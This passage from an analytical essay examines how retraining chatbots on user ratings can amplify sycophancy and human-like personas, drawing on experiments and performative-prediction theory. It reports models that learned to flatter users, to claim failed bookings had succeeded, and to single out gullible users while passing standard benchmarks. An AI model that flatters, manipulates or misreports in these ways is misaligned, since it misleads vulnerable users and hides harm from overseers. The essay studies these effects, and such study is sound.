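The averages hid some differences between countries. Brazilian participants became more inclined to use the human-like chatbot again and to see it as a friend. When the chatbot had a human name and casual manner but no added warmth, Japanese participants trusted it less and were less inclined to use it again. These differences are tentative because only about 100 people in each country tried each version. The conversations were also short and about subjects such as food, and the researchers had forbidden the chatbot to claim a body or emotions. The experiment therefore tested only human-like style, and doesn't show how people would rate a chatbot that claimed, for example, to have missed them.

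The strongest evidence in favour of a human-like persona comes from a live product. In *AI Persona, Service Consumption, and User Intent Entropy*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 9,586 new users of Agnes AI, a Singapore-based chatbot platform, to one of two personas for 18 days. The same model was instructed either to be "relational", which meant sounding like a trusted confidante, speaking of "we" and asking how the user was feeling, or to be stoic, brief and focused on results. People with the relational persona had 8.1% more sessions and 24.2% more exchanges than those with the other persona.

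The relational persona's effect depended heavily on what people wanted. In the first session, it made no significant difference for people who opened by requesting a task, such as making a video. It increased exchanges by 16% for those who opened with small talk, emotional matters or role-play, and by about as much for those seeking information. Over the following days, sessions that opened socially rose by 49.4% and those that opened with a task rose by 12.2%, while those that opened with a search for information showed no clear change. If the teacher had been on this platform, the warmer persona would probably have brought him back more often to talk about his son, but had little effect on how often his neighbour with the yellow leaves returned.

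The average user had only 1.7 sessions in the whole period, so an 8.1% increase is about one extra session for every seven people. The share of users who came back at least once for a social conversation rose by just 1.2 percentage points, so part of the 49.4% increase came from returning users who came back more often. That figure is also less certain than its published margin of error implies, because it comes from a Poisson regression, which assumes that the variance of a count equals its mean. For sessions per user, the variance was about 8 and the mean 1.7. A simpler linear analysis by Li and colleagues does confirm that the relational persona increased sessions overall.

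A bigger problem is that the relational persona, besides being more human-like, was instructed to validate the user before answering and, if the user was upset, to put calming them ahead of being right. Those are close to instructions for sycophancy, and the quarrel experiments suggest that sycophancy alone would make people keener to return. The check-in questions may also have lengthened conversations, because people tend to answer questions. The experiment also compared the relational persona with a deliberately cool one rather than with an ordinary commercial chatbot. It is good evidence that a warm, validating companion brings some people back, but it doesn't show how much of the effect is due to warmth. Li and colleagues also measured use, not ratings, so a company that trains only on thumbs-up would pick up the effect only if the people who returned also rated replies.

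### Whose ratings does the company receive?

So few people rate replies that a small group can dominate the data. Suppose 10% of users treat a chatbot as a friend and rate one message in 100, while everyone else rates one in 1,000. If everyone writes equally often, the 10% supply 53% of the ratings. If they write three times as many messages as other users, which is plausible for people who talk to a chatbot every evening, they supply 77%. A reward model fitted to that data would mostly reflect the tastes of this minority.

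These numbers are invented, and real ones are hard to find. There is some reason to expect a tilt in this direction, partly because people who want a character to behave a certain way have a motive to rate its replies. The pattern of Love reactions at Meta also suggests such a tilt, although it could mean only that affectionate people prefer hearts to other ways of showing approval. Dissatisfied users may also rate often, since a thumbs-down is a quick way to complain.

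The mix of raters can also change over time. Sharma and colleagues found that conversations with at least moderate potential for disempowerment became more common in Claude's user feedback during 2025, and one possible reason they list is a change in who gave feedback. A company that looked only at its ratings might mistake such a change for a change in its users' tastes. Users who dislike a persona may also leave and stop rating, which matters more over several versions of a model.

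A skewed sample of raters probably matters less for sycophancy than for human-likeness. In the quarrel experiments, the effect of sycophancy on ratings didn't vary detectably with people's demographics, personality or attitudes to AI, so a skewed sample would probably still favour replies that take the rater's side. Preferences for human-like replies vary much more. Chatbot Arena's voters slightly disfavoured a human-like tone, people who began with social conversation on Agnes AI came back more often for a persona that had one, and Japanese and Brazilian participants reacted in opposite ways. The choice of raters could therefore decide whether training on feedback makes a model more or less human-like.

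The link between what users want and what they rate highly is fairly firm for sycophancy, at least when the alternative is criticism. For human-likeness, the link is plausible on companion apps and among people who use a general chatbot for company, but weak or even reversed among people who want a task done. People like the teacher, who already call the chatbot by a name and treat it as a friend, matter most for projected personas but have been tested least. Testing the link among them would take an experiment that randomly gives some a reply in which the chatbot claims to have a garden and others an equally kind reply without that claim. The experiment would count only the ratings that people chose to give.

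## What does one round of training on ratings do?

Suppose users do rate replies like Rosa's slightly higher than plain ones. How much more often the next model writes such replies depends on the size of that preference, how often the current model already writes them and how hard the company trains. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, by Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, derives the exact relationship for an idealised form of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The paper is about sycophancy, but the mathematics applies to any trait of a reply, including a human-like manner.

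### How training reweights replies

Reinforcement learning pulls a model towards high rewards while a penalty holds it near its starting point. In a given context x, let P₀(y) be the probability that the starting model gives reply y, and P(y) the probability that the trained model gives it. Training looks for the P that maximises

(average of r(x, y) under P) − (1/λ) × (average of log( P(y) / P₀(y) ) under P).

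The second average, called the Kullback–Leibler divergence, grows as P moves away from P₀. A large λ makes the penalty for moving small. At the best P, shifting a little probability from one reply to another can't raise the total, so r(x, y) − (1/λ) log( P(y) / P₀(y) ) must be the same for every reply. Rearranging gives

P(y) = P₀(y) × exp( λ r(x, y) ) / Z,

where Z is the average of exp(λr) over the starting model's replies. In other words, training multiplies the probability of each reply by a weight that rises exponentially with its reward, then rescales so that the probabilities sum to one.

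Now let A be 1 if a reply has some trait and 0 if it doesn't. The trait's new share is the average of A × exp(λr) over the starting model's replies, divided by Z. Subtracting its old share gives

change in share = Cov( A, exp(λr) ) / Z.

The trait grows exactly when the starting model's replies that have it tend to carry larger weights than those that don't. This can happen even if nobody wants the trait. For example, Meta's model learned to say "bye" because goodbyes and heart reactions tended to occur together.

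If the trait starts with share p, the same formula becomes

change in share = p (1 − p) (m₁ − m₀) / Z,

where m₁ is the average weight of replies with the trait and m₀ the average weight of the rest.

For example, suppose 30% of a model's replies sound like a companion's. Each of them earns a reward of 1.0, every other reply earns 0.5, and λ is 2. The weights are e² ≈ 7.39 and e¹ ≈ 2.72, so Z is 0.3 × 7.39 + 0.7 × 2.72 ≈ 4.12. The change is 0.3 × 0.7 × (7.39 − 2.72) / 4.12 ≈ 0.24, which takes the share from 30% to about 54%. Other starting points give very different results:

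| Starting share | Reward for companion-style replies | Reward for others | λ | Share after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.0 | 0.5 | 2 | 54% |
| 30% | 1.0 | 0.5 | 4 | 76% |
| 1% | 1.0 | 0.5 | 2 | 2.7% |
| 99% | 1.0 | 0.5 | 2 | 99.6% |
| 30% | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2 | 14% |

Because of the factor p(1 − p), one round of training changes the trait's share only slightly when the trait is very rare, since there are few such replies to promote, or nearly universal, since there are few other replies to displace. Still, the 1% share has nearly tripled, so a rare trait could become common if the company repeated the process. If replies without the trait earn higher rewards instead, the same training makes the trait rarer.

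This may partly explain why Yang and colleagues found that the preference stage usually had so little effect. On a test of whether models adopt the user's opinions, one of their models, SmolLM3, already did so 91.8% of the time after supervised fine-tuning, and the preference stage left that figure unchanged. But a lack of room to rise can't explain why, on a test of whether models give up a correct answer when the user pushes back, the preference stage lowered the rate in two of the three models. In Tülu 3, for example, it fell from 50.9% to 45.1%. One would expect such drops if the preference data rewarded standing firm.

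Yang and colleagues' results also show that a rise in opinion-matching between versions need not come from human ratings. In OLMo 3, the largest jump, from 81.8% to 93.5%, came in the stage after preference training, when developers used no human ratings and trained the model by reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

When λ is small, exp(λr) is close to 1 + λr, and the change in a trait's share is approximately λ p(1 − p) times the difference in average reward. Under light training, a trait therefore becomes more common if replies that have it get higher rewards on average. In the first row of the table, this approximation gives 51% instead of 54%. Under heavier training, the highest-scoring replies of each kind count for more, so the difference in average reward may not predict whether the trait becomes more common.

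A company can get a similar effect without changing the model, by generating N replies and sending the one with the highest reward. Chai did this with four. For this method, known as *best-of-N*, Shapira and colleagues' paper gives

change in share = N × Cov( A, U^(N−1) ),

where U is the fraction of the starting model's replies that score no higher than the one in question. Only a reply's rank matters here, not the size of its lead. In the example, every companion-style reply outscores every other reply, so the user gets one whenever at least one of the four candidates is companion-style. The chance of that is 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76%, and it would be the same if the gap in reward were 0.01 instead of 0.5. Real rewards overlap, which makes the effect smaller. A company that fine-tunes on the highest-ranked candidates then writes the result of the selection into the weights.

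### How a slight preference becomes a reward

A fairly mild preference would produce the reward gap in the example. Under the usual model of comparisons, the difference between two replies' rewards is the log-odds that people prefer the first reply to the second, so a gap of 0.5 means people choose the companion-style reply 62% of the time.

The reward model can learn this gap only from comparisons between a reply with the trait and one without it. If it fits people's choices perfectly, the average gap equals the average log-odds that the reply with the trait wins. This average can point in the opposite direction from a simple count of wins. Suppose nine in ten companion-style replies are pleasant and beat a plain reply 60% of the time, while the tenth is creepy and loses 99% of the time. Companion-style replies then win 54% of comparisons overall, yet their average reward is slightly below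 that of plain replies, because the log-odds of a near-certain loss are so negative.

In this case, very light training would make companion-style replies slightly rarer. But with λ at 1, their share would rise from 30% to 37%, because training would almost eliminate the creepy ones and make the rest more common. People's dislike of the worst examples of a persona is therefore weak protection against the persona as a whole.

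One possible reason people prefer agreement is that a rater who shares the user's mistake will think the agreeing reply is correct. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* conjectures that the bias is therefore greatest when the person who wrote the message also judges the reply. The teacher does both when he rates a reply to his complaint about his son, as does almost everyone who rates replies in deployment. If the conjecture is right, training on users' ratings should produce more sycophancy than training on the judgements of independent annotators.

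The paper doesn't test this, and the comparisons that Bhattacharjee and colleagues analysed give it only mixed support. Overall, Chatbot Arena's voters, who judge replies to their own prompts, favoured validation by 8.6 points. The crowdworkers who only imagined being the user favoured it by 10.6 points, and the annotators from five countries by 1.5 points. Arena voters stood out mainly on mistaken moral and interpersonal claims, such as some of the teacher's complaints.

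Much of the preference for validation was also reasonable. Arena voters favoured it by 14.2 points when the user's factual claim was valid. Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that such data could still teach a model that agreeing with users earns reward in general.

### Do reward models favour agreement in practice?

Shapira and colleagues tested three public reward models with 0.4 to 7 billion parameters. They used versions of questions from factual benchmarks, such as TriviaQA and TruthfulQA, in which the user puts some pressure on the model. In one, the user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise and adds that they think it can. In others, the user challenges the model's answer by asking "Are you sure?" For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 replies when told to support the user and 64 when told to be accurate. The reward models then scored all 128.

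Agreeing with the user received a higher average reward than correcting them on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. This share was similar for all three reward models and slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer. So agreement can score higher even when a question has a definite answer. But these reward models gave higher scores to correcting the user on most prompts, and training should make a model less sycophantic on those.

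The researchers then checked whether the gaps predicted behaviour. They had a separate model, a fine-tuned version of Llama 3, write several replies to each prompt, and kept the one with the highest reward. As they increased the number of replies, the chosen one was more often sycophantic on prompts where agreement had received a higher reward, and less often on the others. A version of the same model trained with reinforcement learning was also more sycophantic than the fine-tuned one.

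The prediction was correct, but the test was not very demanding. The same reward model measured the gaps and picked the replies, so the result mainly shows that a gap measured on one model's replies carries over to another's. The comparison with reinforcement learning involved a single pair of models. As the paper acknowledges, some of the measured gap may reflect a preference for confident or encouraging prose, because the agreeing and correcting replies came from different instructions. The experiments used factual questions, so they don't show how often companion-style replies receive higher rewards. If a developer can detect agreement reliably, the same theory gives the smallest penalty on agreement that would stop training from increasing sycophancy.

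### Does the change affect all users?

The formula applies separately in each context. If replies like Rosa's earn more in the teacher's conversations and less in his neighbour's, ideal training makes them more common for him and rarer for the neighbour. Williams and colleagues saw something close to this when they trained Llama 3 8B on ratings from simulated users in four settings:

| Setting | What earned good ratings | What the model learned to do |
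|---|---|---|
| Therapy-like conversations | Support for a harmful wish | Encourage the wish |
| Bookings with a broken booking tool | Good news about the booking | Claim success, or talk the user out of booking |
| Advice on a risky choice | A user who took the risk and enjoyed it | Play down the dangers |
| Political questions | Agreement with the user | Endorse the user's view, however extreme |

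In each round, the researchers collected conversations with the current model, marked the best-rated as good examples and the worst-rated as bad ones, and trained the model on both. They used Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, which learns from single labelled examples and so suits thumbs-up data. They then repeated this with the updated model until ratings stopped rising. The original model had behaved well almost everywhere except in some advice conversations, but harmful behaviour still appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme. The method relied on random variation in the model's replies, so occasional lapses were apparently enough to start the harmful behaviour.

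In the therapy-like setting, Williams and colleagues also ran the version in which only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement. The model received notes about each user, and those on the susceptible users described traits such as gullibility. After training, the researchers gave it the same message with different notes about the sender, a man who had shouted at a colleague and snapped at his wife. The model offered to help him find the causes of his anger when the notes described him as independent, but blamed the people around him when they described him as gullible. In further experiments, where half the users were susceptible, the model could also identify them from arbitrary traits, from small differences in their first message or from what they wrote next, though sometimes less reliably.

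Targeting of this kind is hard to detect. Standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity often showed little change after training, and they showed no change for the model trained with a user population that was 2% susceptible. A persona that emerged only with people who invited it could become stronger from one version to the next without changing benchmark scores.

Two obvious precautions worked poorly. In the therapy-like setting, adding ordinary safety data to the training mix improved the model's benchmark scores but hardly reduced the harmful behaviour. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data helped more in some settings. With bookings, however, it led the trained model to stop lying about whether bookings had succeeded and start discouraging people from booking, which is harder to spot.

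The main weakness is that the users were simulated, so the researchers' instructions determined what they would reward. In the 2% experiment, the notes made the susceptible users fairly easy to identify, and every conversation came from the same setting. In a real product, susceptible users' ratings would be mixed with those of people asking for recipes or help with code, which might weaken the effect. Williams and colleagues reply that the danger remains as long as some users give such ratings, and cite a study in which models trained on human annotators' feedback learned to convince people of wrong answers.

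Meta's later experiment with Love reactions did use real users' ratings, but the researchers weren't looking for manipulation or for differences in how the model treated different users.

Training can also change behaviour in contexts the data didn't cover. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on answers to survey questions from two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans. They controlled the proportion of answers from each group. On questions the training covered, the models leaned further towards the larger group than the data did. On other questions, they also shifted towards the larger group, but by less. Amplification was weakest when training ended with reinforcement learning, and largely disappeared when the models reasoned before answering.

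The experiment also suggests one way a trait could persist after raters stop favouring it. Liu and colleagues started with models that already leaned towards one group. Fine-tuning them on balanced answers removed the lean, but direct preference optimisation, which learns from pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model, left most of it in place even when the data was balanced. The experiment tested political opinions, so the size of the effect may differ for personas, but the choice of training method could matter for both.

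### Does training for warmth also make a model sycophantic?

Users reward sycophancy more consistently than a human-like manner, but that difference would matter less if training for one trait also produced the other. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) is the best test so far of whether training for warmth also makes models more sycophantic.

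The researchers took 1,617 real conversations with ChatGPT and had GPT-4o rewrite the replies to sound warmer while keeping the same content. They then fine-tuned five models on the rewritten replies, ranging from an 8-billion-parameter Llama to GPT-4o. Before and after fine-tuning, they asked each model questions about trivia, common falsehoods, conspiracy theories and medicine. In some versions of the questions, the user also mentioned a feeling, expressed closeness to the model or stated a false belief.

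| What the user added to the question | Extra errors by the warm models, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.4 |
| Admiration for the model or deference to it | 5.2 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| A false belief | 11.0 |
| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

About seven points of the 11-point increase are general inaccuracy, because the warm models were already that much worse when the user stated no belief. This is harmful too, but it isn't sycophancy. Only about four points reflect a greater tendency to go along with what the user said. The effect of sadness is more worrying for companion apps, because people often turn to them when they are unhappy. Expressions of closeness made no significant difference. By this measure, the teacher's friendliness towards Rosa wouldn't make her less accurate, but telling her he was sad might.

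Fine-tuning can damage a model in many ways, so Ibrahim and colleagues ran several checks to see whether warmth itself was responsible:

- The warm models did about as well as the originals on general tests of knowledge and mathematics, except that the smallest lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. They also refused harmful requests at similar rates.
- Warm replies were shorter, but adjusting for length reduced the average increase in errors only from 7.4 to 7.0 points.
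- The researchers fine-tuned three of the models on the same conversations with the replies rewritten in a cold, concise style. Depending on the model and the type of question, errors ranged from 3 points higher than the original's to 13 points lower.
- Instructing the original models to be warm, without any fine-tuning, also tended to reduce accuracy, but less strongly and less consistently.

The cold version is the most convincing check because it used the same conversations and much the same training procedure. Together, these results make fine-tuning in general an unlikely cause. They also fit the persona selection model's prediction that training on a style of reply shifts the whole character, including behaviour that the training examples didn't demonstrate.

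But the experiment didn't isolate warmth perfectly. The researchers counted validating language as warm, so training on the rewritten replies may have directly increased sycophancy to some extent, even though GPT-4o had instructions to preserve their factual content. Warmth is also only part of being human-like. A model can be kind without claiming human experiences, such as having grown figs, and the study doesn't test whether such claims affect accuracy. It also doesn't test whether rewarding sycophancy makes a model more human-like.

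The study used rewritten examples instead of ratings, but an experiment by Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggests that rewarding warmth can have a similar, smaller effect. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model by reinforcement learning, using another language model as the judge. The judge's scoring instructions either emphasised or suppressed values such as empathy and supportiveness. After 1,000 steps, inappropriate agreement was 2.95 percentage points higher with the instructions that emphasised these values. However, the researchers had chosen values likely to make a judge favour sycophancy, and values picked at random sometimes increased inappropriate agreement and sometimes reduced it.

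The side effects of warmth may also depend on the training examples. *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (Cheung and Yang, 2026) found that training for warmth made models more likely to comply with harmful requests from users trying to get around their safeguards. Ibrahim and colleagues' simpler test of refusals had not detected this effect. To test whether warmth itself was the cause, Cheung and Yang rewrote the users' side of the training conversations to be disagreeable and paired it with warm, calming replies, which reduced the problem.

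If the same is true of sycophancy, a model could learn to disagree warmly, given enough examples in its training data. Highly rated conversations may contain few of them. The teacher is more likely to give a thumbs-up when Rosa agrees that his son is selfish than when she kindly suggests that he call his son.

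## When does repeated retraining settle, and on what?

After a company trains a model on ratings and releases it, users rate the new model, and the company can train on those ratings too. If the teacher has got used to Rosa, he may give a low rating to a plainer reply that he would once have accepted. The second batch of ratings would then favour companion-style replies more than the first did. Over many rounds, the replies might keep getting warmer, swing between warm and plain, or settle. The theory of performative prediction gives conditions under which retraining settles and, in simple cases, a formula for where it settles.

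### Models that change their own data

Machine learning theory usually assumes that data come from a fixed source. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) drops this assumption. In its notation, θ stands for a model's parameters and D(θ) for the distribution of data that developers will see once they deploy the model, which can depend on the model itself. For example, a bank that predicts a high risk of default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. A prediction can also make the predicted outcome less likely. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) point out that drivers who hear that a road is clear will fill it up.

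Retraining means fitting a new model to the data that the last one produced:

θ(t+1) = the θ that minimises the average loss over data from D(θ(t)).

A model is *performatively stable* if this step returns the same model. A model's *performative risk* is its average loss on the data it would itself produce, and a model is *performatively optimal* if no other model has a lower performative risk. A stable model is the best one for the data it has produced, but another model might have a lower loss on its own data.

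Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin, and the same algebra applies to chatbot users. Suppose some users want company and others want tasks done. A model predicts that the first group will like a companion-style reply with probability ½ + θ, and the second with probability ½ − θ. Based on the groups' own tastes alone, the true probabilities would be ½ + 0.2 and ½ − 0.2. But people also drift a little towards what the model predicts, which adds 0.2θ to the first probability and subtracts it from the second.

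The prediction is stable when θ = 0.2 + 0.2θ, so θ is 0.25. The model then predicts that 75% of the first group will like the reply, and 75% do. The optimal θ is one third, which lowers the average squared error from 0.188 to 0.183, even though the model then predicts 83% and only 77% like the reply. Exaggerating the difference between the groups makes reactions within each group more uniform and therefore easier to predict, which reduces the error by more than the wrong average adds to it.

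### When does retraining settle?

Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining settles if three quantities are in the right proportion:

- *Sensitivity*, L, limits how much the data change when the model changes. If two models' parameters are a distance of 1 apart, their data differ by at most L. The measure of difference is the earth mover's distance, the least average distance one would have to move the data points to turn one distribution into the other.
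- *Smoothness*, s, limits how much the slope of the loss changes when the data change.
- *Curvature*, γ, is the least rate at which that slope steepens as one moves away from the best model.

Suppose two companies deploy models a distance of 1 apart. Their data then differ by at most L, so the slopes of their losses differ by at most Ls. Since the loss curves by at least γ, a difference of that size can separate the two best models by at most

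ρ = Ls / γ.

If ρ is below 1, each round of retraining brings the two companies' models closer together. Repeated retraining therefore converges to the same stable model from any starting point, and each round multiplies the remaining distance to that model by at most ρ. Ten rounds remove at least 99.9% of the original distance if ρ is 0.5, and at least 65% if ρ is 0.9.

This rules out lock-in, because two companies with the same users and the same training method would end up with the same persona, even if one started with Rosa and the other with a dry assistant. Amplification is still possible, since a model that starts out less warm than the stable persona will become warmer as it is retrained.

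The guarantee needs all of its assumptions. Perdomo and colleagues show that retraining can fail to settle if any one of them is missing.

Without a limit on sensitivity, a stable model may not exist. Suppose a model predicts a number between 0 and 1, and the outcome is 0 when the prediction is at least ½ and 1 when it is lower. Repeated retraining then makes the prediction alternate between 1 and 0 forever. Jumps like this happen when people act on a cut-off. Schools in Wisconsin, for instance, gave extra help to pupils whose predicted chance of graduating fell below a threshold, and the actual chance jumped at the threshold. A chatbot company would create a similar jump if it switched on a companion mode only for users whose predicted liking for that mode passed some level.

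Without curvature in the loss, even very weak feedback can cause large swings. Let θ lie between −1 and 1, and let the deployed θ produce the data y = Lθ. During retraining y is fixed, and the loss is yθ, a straight line in θ. If the company deploys θ = 0.1, y is slightly positive, so the loss is lowest at θ = −1. Deploying that model makes y negative, so the best model is now θ = 1. Retraining then flips between the two extremes for any positive L, however small. Smoothness rules out a related problem, in which a tiny shift in the data changes the slope of the loss so much that the best model jumps.

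### A lasting taste plus feedback

The contraction result says that retraining settles when feedback is weak, but not what it settles on. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, addresses this by splitting people's responses into two parts. When the deployed model predicts f(t) for some item, the average response to that item is

a f* + b f(t).

The stable signal f*, with weight a, is the part of the response that doesn't depend on the model. The feedback strength b is how much the model's prediction moves the response. In Hardt's example, a video site predicts how long people will watch each video. The stable signal might be the video's quality, but the prediction also affects watch time, because the site displays videos with high predictions more prominently.

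At each round, the company chooses the new prediction f to minimise the average of (f − y)² + d f², where y is the response and d is a penalty on large predictions. The minimum is where the slope is zero:

2 ( f − a f* − b f(t) ) + 2 d f = 0.

Solving for f gives the next prediction:

f(t+1) = ( a f* + b f(t) ) / (1 + d).

Hardt doesn't study personas, but as an illustration, let f be the bonus that a reward model predicts for a companion-style reply over a plain one. Then a f* is the bonus users would give if the deployed model had no effect on them. The extra bonus b f(t) arises because a chat model trained on the last prediction has accustomed users to company or driven away those who dislike it.

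Suppose the predicted bonus starts at zero, f* is 1 and a is 0.2.

| Feedback b | Penalty d | Bonus after 1, 2 and 3 rounds | After 10 rounds | In the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0 | 0.20, 0.36, 0.49 | 0.89 | 1.0 |
| 1.1 | 0 | 0.20, 0.42, 0.66 | 3.19 | grows without limit |
| 1.1 | 0.9 | 0.11, 0.17, 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

In general, the bonus settles at a f* / (1 + d − b) if b lies between −(1 + d) and 1 + d. Each round multiplies the gap between the bonus and that value by b / (1 + d).

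In the first row, the final bonus is five times the 0.2 that comes from users' lasting taste. Hardt shows that the same recursion holds for yes-or-no responses if f measures log-odds and there is no penalty. People who would choose the companion-style reply 55% of the time without the loop's influence then end up choosing it 73% of the time. A survey at that point would find a strong liking for companions, but the loop would have produced four-fifths of it, measured in log-odds.

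With the values in the same row, the bonus can also fall. If the company had started with a very companion-like model and a predicted bonus of 3, retraining would have lowered it to 2.6, then 2.28, and eventually to the same 1.0. So with b at 0.8, retraining amplifies a low starting bonus and reduces a high one, but there is no lock-in.

In the second row, each round adds more than the last. This growth can't continue without limit in a real product, because once nearly all replies are companion-style, a larger bonus can change almost nothing. The recursion has a resting value at −2, but it is unstable. The starting point determines whether the bonus rises or falls, since a bonus slightly above −2 keeps rising and one slightly below keeps falling, but the bonus never settles as it would in lock-in.

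The value of b can also be negative, for example if the novelty of a companion wears off and each increase in the predicted bonus reduces users' liking. If b is −0.5, the bonus goes 0.2, 0.1, 0.15, 0.125 and settles at about 0.13, below the 0.2 that users' lasting taste would give by itself. Whether the loop magnifies or dampens a persona therefore depends on the sign of b as well as its size.

The third row has the same strong feedback as the second, but the penalty limits its effect. Developers usually penalise large values for a different reason, to stop a model from fitting chance patterns in its training data. The penalty also changes what retraining settles on. Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) warn in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* that adding enough regularisation to force ρ below 1 can remove the meaningful stable models. In the recursion,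 a very large d would push every predicted bonus towards zero, including the bonus for correct answers.

### Does the ranking of replies survive?

Hardt's main conclusion is that if b is the same for every kind of reply, retraining with a suitable penalty shrinks or stretches all the bonuses by the same factor, so replies end up ranked by users' lasting taste. In Hardt's example, 90% of a click depends on how prominently a site displays an item and 10% on the item's quality, but retraining still settles on quality.

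The company can also get this result without choosing a penalty, by rescaling the predictions to a fixed overall size after each round. Their direction then converges to that of f* however strong the positive feedback is, although stronger feedback slows convergence. This suits a product that uses predictions only to rank candidate replies, since rescaling doesn't change the ranking.

But for personas, b is unlikely to be the same across all replies. Suppose users' lasting taste gives a bonus of 0.3 to practical, accurate replies and 0.2 to companion-style ones. People may not grow much fonder of accuracy by getting more of it, so let b be 0.2 for the practical replies. They may well grow attached to a companion, so let b be 0.8 there. Without a penalty, the practical bonus settles at 0.3 / 0.8, or about 0.38, and the companion bonus at 0.2 / 0.2, or 1.0. The loop can therefore favor a trait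 that people become attached to over one they would have valued more without it. Hardt allows for feedback that varies in this way and notes that the stable predictions then need not match f*.

Random error can also build up in the loop. A company trains on a finite sample of ratings, so each predicted bonus is slightly off, and the error affects the next model, its users and their ratings. With b at 0.8, no penalty and independent errors of equal size, the variance of the predicted bonus eventually reaches 2.8 times what a single round would cause. Gao, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Inference under Performativity*, derive how this error spreads in general. In their experiments, the usual confidence regions, which count only the latest round's sampling error, could contain the stable model far less often than they should. One experiment involved a language-model system with a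 router that helps determine which responses the router later learns from. Because early errors carry forward, part of a persona's growth over two or three versions may come from a chance excess of warm ratings early on.

### Settling is not the same as settling well

Retraining can settle on something harmful, because the stable signal is whatever people keep rewarding regardless of the model. That could be the quality of a video, but it could also be flattery. People in the quarrel experiments preferred a chatbot that took their side. If that preference is lasting, f* is positive for flattery, and retraining settles on flattery. Weak feedback would make this outcome more predictable but no better for the teacher or his son.

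The company wouldn't find any warning in its data either. It can check whether a model is stable by collecting new ratings, retraining and seeing whether anything changes. A stable model that flatters users passes this check, because their ratings confirm that they like flattery. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers, where people hear nothing that challenges their beliefs.

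Accurate predictions don't prevent retraining from settling on a bad outcome either. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that predictions can match the outcomes they cause so well that the model seems to have no influence on them, yet still have the highest possible performative risk. Suppose users have no taste of their own, and the chance that they like a companion-style reply is whatever the model predicts. Any prediction then comes true, so retraining keeps whichever one it started with. A prediction of 50% explains none of the variation in ratings and has a squared error of 0.25, the worst possible in this case, while a prediction of 100% would have no error. This is the case where a is 0 and b is 1 in the recursion, and whatever persona the company started with would persist.

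One might conclude that a company should look for the performatively optimal model instead. That can be worse for users. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner split the performative risk of a new model θ into two parts, using the data D(φ) from the current model φ:

risk of θ on D(θ) = (risk of θ on D(φ)) + (risk of θ on D(θ) − risk of θ on D(φ)).

A model can lower the first part by *learning*, or fitting people as they are now, and the second by *steering*, or moving people towards behaviour on which it scores better. If the loss counts disapproval, it is easiest to score well with users who approve of nearly everything, so a performatively optimal chatbot may score well because it has made its users easier to please.

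An example in *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) shows how far apart the two targets can be. To apply it to personas, let θ, between 0 and 1, be how companion-like the chatbot is. Suppose users like that manner only to the extent that they are used to it, so their liking is 0.75θ. The company's loss is θ²/2, the cost of maintaining the persona, minus θ times users' liking.

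Each round of retraining treats users' current liking as fixed, so the best θ equals that liking. A chatbot that starts at 1 moves to 0.75, then 0.56, then 0.42, and eventually settles at 0, with no persona. It is bound to settle because ρ is 0.75. But once the chatbot's effect on users is counted, the loss is θ²/2 − 0.75θ², or −0.25θ², which is highest at 0 and lowest at 1. Retraining therefore ends at the worst model by the company's own measure, while the best would be the most companion-like one, with users who have grown to like it.

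Many people would prefer the outcome of retraining in this case. Performative risk measures how well a model does on the developer's chosen loss, and nothing in the theory guarantees that this loss tracks what is good for users, so a model can be stable or optimal without being safe.

Stable and optimal models must be close together when the loss is not too sensitive to the data and feedback is weak enough. Perdomo and colleagues show that their parameters differ by at most 2ML/γ, where M limits how much the loss itself can change with the data. Miller and colleagues reply that M is often so large that this bound is uninformative, as in the example above.

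Companies don't rely on retraining alone. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe methods that look for the optimal model by deploying variations on the current one and moving towards those that do better. Choosing between chatbots by A/B test is a crude version of this, because each group's engagement includes its version's effects on users during the test. In the example, a long enough test would favour the more companion-like version, even though retraining on the ratings would make the persona fade. A seven-day test like Meta's would pick up only effects that appear within a week, but a test lasting months could let slower ones influence the choice too.

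### What happens when feedback is strong?

When ρ is above 1, retraining can diverge or swing back and forth, as the examples have shown. Even then, a cleverer method can find the recursion's stable model directly. With b at 1.1 and no penalty, two rounds of retraining are in principle enough to determine b, and simple algebra then gives the resting value of −2.

Anagnostides and colleagues prove that this doesn't work in general. Finding an approximately stable model is PPAD-complete even when ρ is barely above 1, if the required precision is high enough. That makes it as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player gains by deviating alone. A solution always exists in these problems, but researchers doubt that any efficient method can find one in every case. The result holds even for a squared loss and data that depend linearly on the model, as in Hardt's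 recursion.

In these hard cases, by contrast, many parameters affect one another's data, and each has to stay within limits, such as between 0 and 1. Without limits, finding the stable model would only require solving a set of linear equations. Personas have such limits, because the share of replies that claim friendship must be between 0% and 100%. But the proof concerns the worst case, and a real product's users may well respond more simply.

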